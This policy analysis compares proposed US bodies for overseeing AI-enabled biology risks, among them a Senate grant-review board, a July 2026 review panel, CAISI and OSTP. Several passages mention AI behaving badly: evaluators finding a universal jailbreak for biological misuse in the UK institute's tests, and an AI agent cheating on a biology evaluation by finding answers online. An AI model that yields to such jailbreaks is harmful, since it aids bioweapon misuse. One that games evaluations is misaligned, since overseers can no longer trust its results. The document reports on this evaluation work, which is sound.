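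The pathogen requirement would exclude many other models. One example is the successor to Evo 2 discussed earlier, whose developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. The board could add new kinds of experiment to the dual-use category, but the research would still have to involve a high-consequence pathogen. A general genome model would therefore probably be exempt from review, even if someone could later fine-tune it on Ebola. A company that took no federal money would always be exempt.

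The board would also normally make its decision before the model existed, so its members would have to estimate from a grant application what the finished model could do. They might be able to require the university to keep the weights on secure servers, since the bill lets them set security controls for work they approve. But the bill doesn't require a new review when a developer wants to release a model.

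The board might not have anyone who could make the estimate. None of the nine seats is for an AI specialist, and staff must have expertise in the life sciences or national security, which would rule out a machine-learning engineer with no background in either. The board could set up panels of outside experts to provide AI expertise.

### The review panel in the July 2026 policy

The independent third-party review body has a narrower job. Under the U.S. Government policy, funding agencies set up one panel for the whole government. When an agency is considering a project that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researchers and their institution submit an assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the work from becoming such research. The panel studies both and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable and within 30 in an expedited case.

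The agency then decides, so the panel is formally weaker than the board that Paul and Peters want. Each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no such concern. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations.

The policy's list of fields from which the panel should draw members includes microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and agricultural preparedness, but not AI, although the panel can add other fields itself. The omission makes some sense because a software-only project would not normally reach the panel. But it would be a weakness when a laboratory asked to build a virus that a model had designed, because the panel would need to know how often that model's predictions are right. The panel could also learn a good deal from such cases about what design tools can do, and could include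 some of this in its annual report.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the panel, and it is unclear whether they did. A delay would not let risky projects through, because the funding suspension that President Trump ordered in May 2025 stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. But a delay would make scientists with legitimate projects wait longer.

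It is also uncertain whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to the panel, because the policy does not mention the act. That depends on the members, since the act does not cover a group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The policy calls for "officials and subject matter experts". If any of those experts come from outside government, the panel would look much like an ordinary advisory committee and would then have to follow the same rules as the present board.

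Being subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act would not necessarily make the panel's files public, since NIH committees that judge grant applications work under the act and routinely close their meetings. Officials could avoid the act by appointing only federal employees, but it would then be hard to call the panel a third party.

Even government auditors did not receive the names of the members of an earlier federal committee on enhanced pathogens, according to U.S. Right to Know. The committee's chair, Chris Hassell, said NIH staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. The new panel must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether the names will be made public.

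### A single agency

The proposals for a single agency would go beyond grants and create a regulator. One of the most detailed is in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, part of its April 2025 report to Congress. The commission found that many agencies with biosafety or biosecurity duties treat them as peripheral to their main work. It suggested creating a body in the Department of Commerce to look for emerging risks, fund research on safer methods, spread good practice, oversee the rules and work with other countries.

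This body would have the power to oversee the select agent programme, enforce DNA screening and license high-containment laboratories. It would also test equipment and tools itself, which the present board has no money to do. AI has a small part in the plan, mostly as a tool for judging whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous. The body would also help other agencies adapt their cybersecurity policies to biological algorithms and data.

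In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, a February 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Friedrichs adopts the commission's proposal. Friedrichs complains that responsibility for laboratories is split among several departments, and would put the Commerce body in charge of biosafety. That body would monitor compliance, take reports of accidents and "interrupt irresponsible research". But the White House science office would work with AI companies on safety practices, so AI would fall largely outside the new body's remit.

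The Federation of American Scientists leaves open where an agency should sit. Its June 2026 paper, by Sam Weiss Evans, sets seven requirements for any new institution:

- identify a danger before deciding which existing tool might fit it;
- consult several sectors without letting one dominate;
- cover the whole of research and development, including private work, remotely operated laboratories and AI-enabled design;
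- create new kinds of rules when the old ones fail;
- test rules on a small scale first;
- see each solution through until it is in use;
- revise the rules regularly, much as programmers release new versions of software.

These requirements suit AI better than either grant-review design, because they cover private companies and assume the rules will have to change. But they describe how a good agency would behave, not its powers, budget or appointments, which politicians would still have to negotiate. An agency could have all seven requirements in its founding law and still be slow or fall under the influence of the industry it regulates.

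NTI's proposed agency would help build safety into research and manufacturing, and Snyder and colleagues call for a "fully independent" governance system. The proposals rely heavily on one another, so support for an independent successor is less broad than it looks. The commission cites Snyder and colleagues, Friedrichs cites the commission, and the Federation of American Scientists presents its requirements as a way to carry out the commission's recommendation.

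In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center proposed dividing the work between a new office for biological data, a unified law on high-risk research, and federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories above certain thresholds. Their main recommendations do not include one central biosafety agency. Developers would have to test powerful models for biological risks before release and report incidents afterwards. A federal body would set the standards, possibly CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

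Of all these designs, this one deals most directly with AI. It would require developers to reveal more about the biological data they train on, and it would restrict access to the most sensitive datasets. The disadvantage is that several offices would each see only part of the problem. A model might pass its tests while the data office was concerned about a dataset that would make that model dangerous, so someone would have to make sure the two offices shared information.

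### How the designs compare

The designs differ on the six points set out at the start, and in what they would do:

| | Paul–Peters board | July 2026 panel | Commerce body | Belfer Center plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Reviews grants; decisions bind agencies | Reviews grants; makes recommendations | Regulates, and funds research | Regulates through several bodies |
| Reach over AI | Some federally funded models | Only plans to make an agent that a model designed | Limited in the present plans | Powerful models, automated laboratories and data |
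| Control of agenda | Can examine any federal life-sciences proposal | Can audit a share of applicants' statements | Would look for new risks itself | Depends on the law |
| AI expertise | No reserved seat | Not listed, but the panel can add it | Not specified | Could come from CAISI |
| Speed | 120 days per project | 90 days per project | No deadline | Tests before release |
| Sensitive information | Clearances and access to agency records | Agencies can share intelligence | Confidential channels would need rules | Mandatory incident reports |
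| Independence | Strong from funders, weaker from the President | Funders set it up | Under the commerce secretary | Depends on the host |

The 90-day and 120-day limits are much shorter than the 14 months the present board has averaged on policy questions, but they apply only to single projects. Neither reviewer would have to report on how companies should test chatbots, when developers should withhold model weights, or most of the other subjects in the 2024 charge. The panel could therefore handle every case on time without giving the government an answer to that charge.

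A regulator would have more reason to study those subjects because it would have to write rules about them, but it would take longer to create. The Commerce proposal needs a new law, money and staff, and the regulator would then have to compete with the companies it oversaw to hire AI specialists.

### Objections to a new gatekeeper

Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science policy office, told the Senate homeland security committee in July 2024 that officials had re-examined and revised the old system for more than twenty years. After the laboratory accidents of 2014, for example, the White House asked two expert groups to evaluate the rules and recommend improvements. This history is a reason to doubt that the system was beyond repair. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology is less impressed by it, because modernising the policy on dual-use research took ten years.

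Scientists also have reason to worry about the Paul–Peters board's workload. Agencies would have to notify it of every life-sciences award, and NIH alone makes tens of thousands a year. The board would study only a small share closely. But if it received as many cases as NIH counted under the old dual-use policies, 200 to 300 a year, its members would have to decide about one every working day, even though most of them could keep outside jobs.

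The penalties could increase that number. Under the bill, an agency employee who knowingly breaks the certification rules would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance. A cautious official would probably refer a doubtful project to the board, so a vaccine researcher could wait four months for approval of an experiment that posed little danger.

Paul and Peters included some answers to these concerns in the bill. Scientists would hold a majority of the seats, and the board would have to consider the benefits of research as well as its risks. In a public health emergency or a national security case, an agency could ask for a faster review and fund the work temporarily if it heard nothing within 15 days. The bill would also stop agencies from having the final say on research they want to fund.

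The bill's timetable needs to be fixed. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval, but the section that lets the board give approval would take effect only after 270 days. Read literally, this would stop all new high-risk grants, including emergency ones, for about three months. The President would also have only 30 days to appoint eight members who qualify for high-level security clearances.

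A new board that could only block federal grants would miss some of the cases that worry people most. U.S. Right to Know describes a privately funded laboratory that voluntarily told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention it planned to combine parts of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The Paul–Peters board could not have vetoed that project, because no federal agency was paying for it.

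A more modest option is to align the agencies' rules. The Congressional Research Service describes a federal biorisk policy that would give research institutions a consistent review process. This could reduce the paperwork that scientists complain about without creating another body, but it would do little about AI unless the common policy covered it.

### Independent of whom?

The Paul–Peters board would be well protected from the agencies that fund biology. Its members could not have been federal employees in the previous three years. Each agency would lend it at least one full-time employee for technical help, but the bill forbids agency staff to influence decisions on research their agency funds. The July 2026 panel is much less protected. The funding agencies set it up, officials can sit on it, and the Executive Office of the President has final clearance over how agencies carry out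 the policy.

A Commerce body would be independent of NIH but would have its own conflict of interest. The commission chose Commerce partly for its "culture of promoting innovation", and the new body would pay for research as well as regulate it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A body that wanted American biotechnology to overtake China's might be slow to restrict a popular American AI model.

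None of the plans covers independence from AI companies in much detail. The Senate bill treats participation in high-risk biology as a potential conflict of interest but does not mention ties to AI developers. The board would write its own conflict rules with the government's ethics office and could include such ties. If it did not, a biologist employed by an AI company could vote on a grant for a rival model.

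Independence from the President is harder to secure. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all the members of the National Science Board, even though their six-year terms, fixed by law, had seemed to offer some protection. The law sets the length of a term but does not limit the President's power to end it early. Fixed terms for the biosecurity board's members would have the same weakness.

Under the Senate bill, the President could dismiss a member only for reasons such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and would have to send Congress a report on the facts within ten days. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld almost the same wording for the Federal Trade Commission. But in 2025 the court let President Trump keep dismissed members of several protected commissions out of office while they challenged their removal. The clause therefore protects members less reliably than its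 wording suggests, although having to explain a dismissal publicly might still discourage some.

The bill would also let a single President greatly influence the board without dismissing anyone. All nine members would start unstaggered four-year terms at about the same time. The President who signed the bill would choose the whole board, and the next President would soon be able to choose nearly all of the following one. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms. In May 2025 the Supreme Court distinguished the Federal Reserve from other protected agencies, citing its unusual structure and history. A new research board could adopt similarly long terms, but it would not have the Federal Reserve's history.

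Bodies whose members the President neither appoints nor removes have better protection. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, for example, advises Congress on the health programme for older Americans and reports every March and June. Its 17 members are appointed by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office and has a 15-year term that only Congress can end early. Being part of the legislative branch is not enough without such rules. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whom the President appoints.

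Only a board limited to giving advice could have this protection. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a board under the Comptroller General could not veto grants or license laboratories. It could study AI models, choose its own subjects and publish its advice on fixed dates. It would have no power over companies, and federal agencies might share less with it than with a board of their own. Congress could also close the board by ending its funding, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

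## Could a government AI safety institute give the advice?

A government AI safety institute could give part of the advice. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests some AI models before their release, though only if the developers agree. It can therefore learn things that the biosecurity board cannot, and it is well placed to advise on what a model can do in biology and how well its safeguards work. It is less suited to advising on whether scientists should do or publish particular research.

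### What CAISI is

CAISI is an office in NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote AI 800-1, the draft guidance that the board was asked to build on. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST.

By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

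The 2025 change altered the office's work as well as its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the office as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. The office helps companies develop voluntary standards, compares American models with foreign ones, and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

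Biosecurity remained part of CAISI's work after the change. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the administration's July 2025 plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating leading models for national security risks, together with agencies that know about biological risk. The board had received its AI charge eight months earlier but heard nothing from the new administration, which gave some closely related work to CAISI.

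CAISI's size is hard to establish. NIST's page has no staff or budget figures. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a company's blog, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at $55 million, but that sum may cover all of NIST's AI work. Even a fifth of it would be more than fifty times the biosecurity board's estimated annual cost.

### What testers can learn before a release

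In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration. CAISI therefore has agreements to test unreleased models from five major American developers.

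Early access is useful because testing a finished product may not reveal what the underlying model can do. Suppose a company is a month from releasing a chatbot whose filters block most questions about dangerous viruses. An outsider who tests it after the launch will see mainly refusals. With the company's cooperation, a government tester could first ask the questions with the filters off, to learn what the model can answer, and then try to get the same answers with the filters on. If the model can answer many of the questions and its filters are easy to get around, the company still has time to improve the filters before release.

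The board could ask the company for a summary of the same tests, but it has no means of repeating them. CAISI's testers are also government employees, so they can discuss a company's results among themselves without the notices and minutes that an advisory committee must produce.

CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. It has assessed several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It could presumably do the same for biological design tools such as Evo 2.

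A test result can mislead even when the tester has full access. For example, an AI agent may score well on a biology task because it found the answer online, a kind of cheating that CAISI's research blog has covered. NIST also warns that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Finding such faults in a company's report is close to NIST's ordinary work, but a committee of biologists would struggle to do it.

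On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Two years and three days earlier, officials had asked the board how to evaluate AI models. CAISI may be able to test a model within weeks, but its guidance can take as long as a committee's report.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute's work shows what a government tester can find out about biology. Like CAISI, the institute has dropped "Safety" from its name. The two tested a model together before its release, when both were still called safety institutes, and have run at least one joint exercise since, according to NIST.

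In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British institute described a study in which non-specialists wrote laboratory procedures for producing live virus from its genetic material. Those who had an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure as those who had only the internet.

The institute also tests safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of prohibited questions. Its specialists found one for biological misuse in about ten minutes with one model. Another model, released six months later, had much better safeguards, and finding a jailbreak took them more than seven hours.

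Neither result shows how dangerous the models are. The first study went no further than written procedures. The jailbreak times compare only two models, and a malicious user might be less skilled than the institute's specialists, or more patient. Still, both studies cover subjects that officials brought to the board in 2024.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In November 2026 the White House gave NIST a large practical job in biosecurity. A policy of 5 November covers everyone who takes federal life-sciences money and wants to buy synthetic DNA or RNA. The fullest account is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Once the policy is in full force, in October 2027, an order will go through these steps:

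1. The laboratory chooses a supplier from a public list. The health department will keep the list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
2. The supplier checks that the customer is legitimate.
3. The supplier sends any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, to a screening service that NIST has verified.
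4. The service looks for "sequences of concern", stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST maintains the list of these and the algorithm for identifying them.
5. If the service flags the order, it reports this to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also reports any concern that it cannot resolve.

The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

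The 2024 rules that this policy replaces mostly relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, verify the screening services and test them with simulated attacks to find what they miss.

AI makes this job harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect. A design tool might, for example, change much of a toxin's sequence but keep its harmful function, so that the sequence no longer resembles anything on the list. NIST therefore has to keep testing the screening against new design tools, which takes skill in both machine learning and protein engineering. It already works with companies to improve screening and looks for ways to reduce the risks from AI design tools, through a programme described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid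 Sequences*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends basing enforceable rules on the benchmarks that NIST has developed.

Setting these standards is partly a matter of judgement. If NIST lists too many sequences, vaccine researchers will wait while someone investigates harmless orders, but a list that is too short might let a dangerous order through. NIST will have to weigh scientific benefit against security every time it revises the list, and an adviser on AI-enabled biology would have to make a similar judgement.

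The policy has obvious gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives several specialists' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange. The policy does not cover privately funded customers. It also does not cover the developers of design tools, since its duties fall on suppliers and their customers.

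Money is another problem, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds. The policy came out fifteen months after President Trump's deadline, so giving biosecurity work to a technical agency does not guarantee that it will be done quickly.

The job also belongs to NIST as a whole, and the published accounts do not describe it as CAISI's. Giving NIST the job is good evidence that the government trusts it with technical questions about biology and AI, but weaker evidence that CAISI has the biologists to answer them.

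### Does CAISI have enough biologists?

CAISI has some people who work on biology. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions briefing CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards. But the administration seems to have expected CAISI to need help, since the AI Action Plan tells it to work with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

CAISI could get some of that help from other parts of the government. It is supposed to work with the rest of NIST, presumably including the specialists in DNA screening. NIST says it also has an agreement with the Department of Energy to coordinate work on AI in fields that include biotechnology.

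CAISI's page names the agencies with which it should coordinate its evaluations: the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The list is not exhaustive, but its more awkward omission is the health department, which includes NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff know most about pathogens and outbreaks. Congress gave the health department a seat on the biosecurity board but left out the Commerce Department. Seconding a few staff between the two departments would help with both gaps.

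### Voluntary access and a weak legal position

No federal law gives an agency broad power over AI developers, so a company can refuse to let CAISI test an unreleased model. It could also offer access too late for a proper test, or decline to renew its agreement after an unwelcome result. No public evidence shows that any of the five companies has done any of these things. But CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, so it may hesitate to recommend measures that would be expensive for them.

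This problem remains after the White House accord of September 2026. AI companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls on risks that include biosecurity, with internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord lets companies largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release, which CAISI already does for the companies that agree.

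In early October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and contacts with industry (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). CAISI could supply it with evidence about biology, but the force may also take over some of CAISI's role as the companies' main contact in government.

CAISI's agreements also cover only part of the field, because the five companies build general models and many biological design tools come from universities and non-profit institutes. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Stephanie Guerra of RAND said that openly available tools and data were more concerning than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Guerra, who led a RAND report in August that recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, favours tiers of access to the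 riskiest data. CAISI could test an open tool after its release, but to test one earlier it would have to learn that the tool existed and persuade the research group to cooperate.

CAISI's existence is fairly insecure. A commerce secretary reorganised it in 2025, and a later one could presumably redirect or close it. It has nevertheless kept publishing assessments through two changes of name, while the biosecurity board fell silent despite having a statute behind it. Being useful to the administration has so far protected CAISI better than a statute protected the board, but depending on the administration's support also makes it riskier for CAISI to give unwelcome advice.

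Congress could strengthen this work through legislation and funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine a Senate and a House bill into one law on DNA screening. The Commerce Department would write binding rules for all suppliers, and NIST would test the screening services, including against AI-designed sequences. For AI models, the Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. Auditors would add capacity, but companies might seek lenient ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes funding for NIST and CAISI its first recommendation.

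### The duty to help industry

CAISI would advise on the risks of American AI models while working to help the companies that sell them. That is a conflict of interest, though a less direct one than NIH has when it oversees research it funds, because CAISI does not fund the models.

The conflict would matter most when a precaution was burdensome. Suppose CAISI found that a popular American model gave dangerous help with virology, and that the only reliable remedy was to delay its release by three months. The office recommending the delay would also have duties to keep the United States ahead in AI standards and to resist foreign rules. A European regulator might well quote the recommendation to support a new restriction.

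CAISI's staff could still report the result honestly, and NIST has a long tradition of neutral measurement, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had. Most of the individual models NIST names in its recent assessment notices are Chinese, and a company may insist that tests of an unreleased American model stay confidential. A public advisory board could at least ask why CAISI had kept a result private.

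### Measuring a model and advising on research

A perfect test of a model would still leave much of the board's charge unanswered. CAISI and the rest of NIST could contribute to the charge's seven areas as follows:

| Area of the 2024 charge | What CAISI or NIST could contribute |
|---|---|
| Criteria for publication | Evidence of how much a paper or dataset would help a misuser |
| Evaluations of models | Most of the answer |
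| Guidance for developers | Most of the answer, since NIST writes it |
| Safeguards on models in use | Tests of how easily people get past them |
| Education for scientists | Material on AI, but little on laboratory practice |
| Proportion between safeguards and risk | Estimates of the risk, but not of the medical benefit |
| Sharing results, data and models | Security standards, but not who deserves access |

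If a university wanted to publish a table showing how thousands of mutations help a virus escape antibodies, CAISI could train one model with the table and one without it, then compare how well they predict the effects of mutations that neither has seen. If the table makes almost no difference, the university can probably publish it without much worry. A large difference would make the decision harder, because vaccine developers may need the table, other laboratories may be about to produce the same data, and countries where the virus circulates may object if only Americans can see it.

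CAISI's test cannot determine how much weight each of these deserves. The board split 12 to 6 over a bird flu paper in 2012, partly because members disagreed about how directly someone could use the data. Better measurements might have narrowed that split. The rest of the disagreement was about how much risk the public should accept to prepare for a pandemic, which is an odd question for a measurement agency.

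Measurements are most useful when officials have decided beforehand how to respond to them. Panjabi recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The White House team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. It found no unusual rise in cases, so it did not wake the President.

Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to a specific action. One is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required expert judgement. CAISI could design a test for that and run it on every major model. Biologists, doctors and security officials would have to help decide how many novices must succeed before action is taken, and whether that action should be a delayed release, tighter control of DNA orders or limits on a line of research.

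## Could the White House science office take on the role?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could do part of the job, and the July 2026 policy already requires it to convene a group of officials to monitor AI in biology. OSTP can study any model, including a company's chatbot, and put what it learns straight into federal policy. But it cannot give independent advice on policies it wrote, and the White House lost most of its biosecurity staff after President Trump returned to office.

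### What the office does

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the President on science and technology. It writes many of the policies that agencies running laboratories or awarding research grants must follow, but it does neither itself. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also an assistant to the President.

OSTP issued the July 2026 policy on high-risk research. It also issued the 2024 rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which President Biden had ordered as part of his policy on AI. Much of the advice the biosecurity board might give on AI would therefore reach OSTP, whoever had asked for it.

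The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 will also give OSTP information that the board would have to request. Each year, funding agencies must send OSTP's director a report on the projects that the independent panel reviewed, with any suggestions for changing the system. The report must also include what research institutions have told the agencies about dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that receives no federal money. OSTP can also audit the records of researchers' statements about their own projects.

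OSTP's remit extends beyond biomedical research, so it avoids the doubts about whether the board may advise on chatbots. Its power over companies is less clear. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) of Georgia wrote to Kratsios to ask whether existing oversight could prevent AI from contributing to new biological weapons, and what further authority OSTP needed from Congress. He asked for answers by 17 July, but OSTP does not seem to have published a reply.

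### The group on AI and biology

The policy covers the group in one sentence: OSTP "will convene an interagency group to monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including research done wholly by computer. The group's only stated task is to monitor, so Nextgov overstated its role by describing it as a new oversight body. The policy does not give the group the power to test a model, delay a release or block a grant, or require it to recommend anything.

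OSTP has no deadline for convening the group. The policy also does not specify which agencies belong to the group or whether it will publish its findings. By early December 2026, OSTP did not appear to have announced a meeting, a list of members or a report. The Congressional Research Service described the policy's treatment of computational research in a briefing on 16 November but did not mention the group. The group may still have met without a public announcement.

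The same policy provides for a group to align the agencies' plans for implementing it, and refers to a working group on privately funded research. A meeting of either group would not show that anyone was monitoring AI.

If OSTP chose the members well, the AI group could help close the gap between the health and commerce departments. OSTP could have CAISI's testers meet with NIH's virologists without changing a charter or a statute.

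### What officials gain and lose by meeting alone

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to a group made up only of federal officials, so such a group can act much faster. Suppose CAISI discovers that a newly released model can redesign a toxin so that DNA screening misses it. The group could meet the same day, hear from the FBI and the intelligence agencies, examine the sequences and ask NIST to start updating its screening list. The board would first have to comply with the Act's rules on notice, closed meetings and public papers.

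But the officials might need help deciding whether CAISI was right. The best specialist on that toxin might work at a university, and the people who know the model best might work for its developer. Officials can consult such people individually or invite written comments. In June 2025, for example, the research consortium EBRC suggested in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) how OSTP's new DNA rules could assess screening, and argued for regular updates.

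Companies have had much closer contact. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting on biological defence in July 2025. In 2026 it held private briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Officials probably learned unpublished information from these briefings. But an academic who knew of a flaw in a company's tests could not have pointed it out, because outsiders did not know what the company was presenting.

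An all-federal group doesn't have to announce its meetings, keep public minutes or explain its members' disagreements. People can request OSTP's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials can usually withhold drafts and internal advice. The public would have access to even less if the National Security Council, the President's forum for defence and foreign policy, ran the group, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the act does not cover the council.

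### How many people work on biosecurity?

The Post's report of 17 August 2026 has the fullest account of White House staffing. Three former officials, two of whom had worked for both Biden and Trump, said that as many as 30 people worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. These staff coordinated the agencies that deal with biological dangers and gave senior officials scientific advice.

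SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) quotes a news report with separate figures for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a White House office that plans for major outbreaks.

| Period | Reported staff |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 in the pandemic office |
| End of the Biden administration | Up to 30 on biological security across the White House |
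| After the cuts that began in 2025 | At times, nobody working solely on biosecurity |
| July 2026 | Two in the pandemic office |

The 30 may include the 15. None of the figures shows how many biologists OSTP itself employs.

The people who filled in after the cuts included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The White House removed everyone from the pandemic office, then revived it in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Congress created the office in December 2022, in the same law that set the biosecurity board's present duties. Both bodies went unstaffed even though they still existed under that law.

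The Post's sources were anonymous, and some may resent the administration that cut their field. The White House did not answer the paper's questions about staffing. An official said the White House had been developing policy for more than a year. The official also called the Biden-era rules on DNA orders inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on them. The official had a point, since the rules that replaced them in November 2026 are stronger and include verified screening and real penalties.

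The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) warns against treating every reorganisation as a decline. The administration moved pandemic planning into the National Security Council (NSC), which already handled other biodefence work, and the think tank considers the earlier separation a weakness. But it accepts that the cuts left too few people. It wants more biodefence staff at the NSC and the national security adviser in charge, which would presumably give OSTP a supporting role.

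There were some signs of rebuilding by August. The Post cited a Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. No newer count of the whole team seems to have appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of it has been rebuilt.

A few capable people could run the AI group if the agencies supplied the specialists. But the administration also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence's office that dealt with biological threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those agencies would therefore be less able to help OSTP.

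### The President's outside advisers

The White House has its own panel of outside experts, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Its members are volunteers who advise the President directly. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 with room for 24 members, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). He named the first 13 members fourteen months later.

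Only one of the announced PCAST members, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Most of the others run or used to run technology companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists, and most of the members from industry were heads of research or technology.

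*Science*, quoted in SEJ's *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, called the new list "heavily skewed" towards AI and quantum computing. The panel's members certainly know more about the AI industry than the biosecurity board does, but they are much weaker on biology. The members closest to the field are probably David Friedberg, who used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam, who runs a neurotechnology start-up. Nobody on the March list held a post in infectious disease or biosecurity, although the President could use the eleven empty seats to change that.

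Testing AI for dangerous biology also takes different knowledge from building or selling it. The executives could ask their own safety staff, but the council would then depend on the companies whose models it was judging. If it considered when developers should withhold a model's weights, its advice would affect Meta, which has released the weights of many models. That question could affect the businesses of perhaps half the council's members, whereas one or two members of the biosecurity board might have to withdraw from such a discussion.

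The council has somewhat more formal freedom than the board, because committees that advise the President do not need a federal officer to approve their agendas, but White House officials lead it. When the President announced the members, its co-chairs were Kratsios and David Sacks, the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks wrote that its recommendations would ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI, and Kratsios emphasised American workers and technological leadership. Neither mentioned biosecurity in the remarks that Taylor quotes.

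Earlier councils have worked on biosecurity. In November 2016, two months before President Obama left office, his council sent him a letter on protecting the country from biological attack. The present council does not appear to have announced any biosecurity work, but it could take up AI-enabled biology if the President or its co-chairs wanted it to.

### Can the office that writes the policy advise on it?

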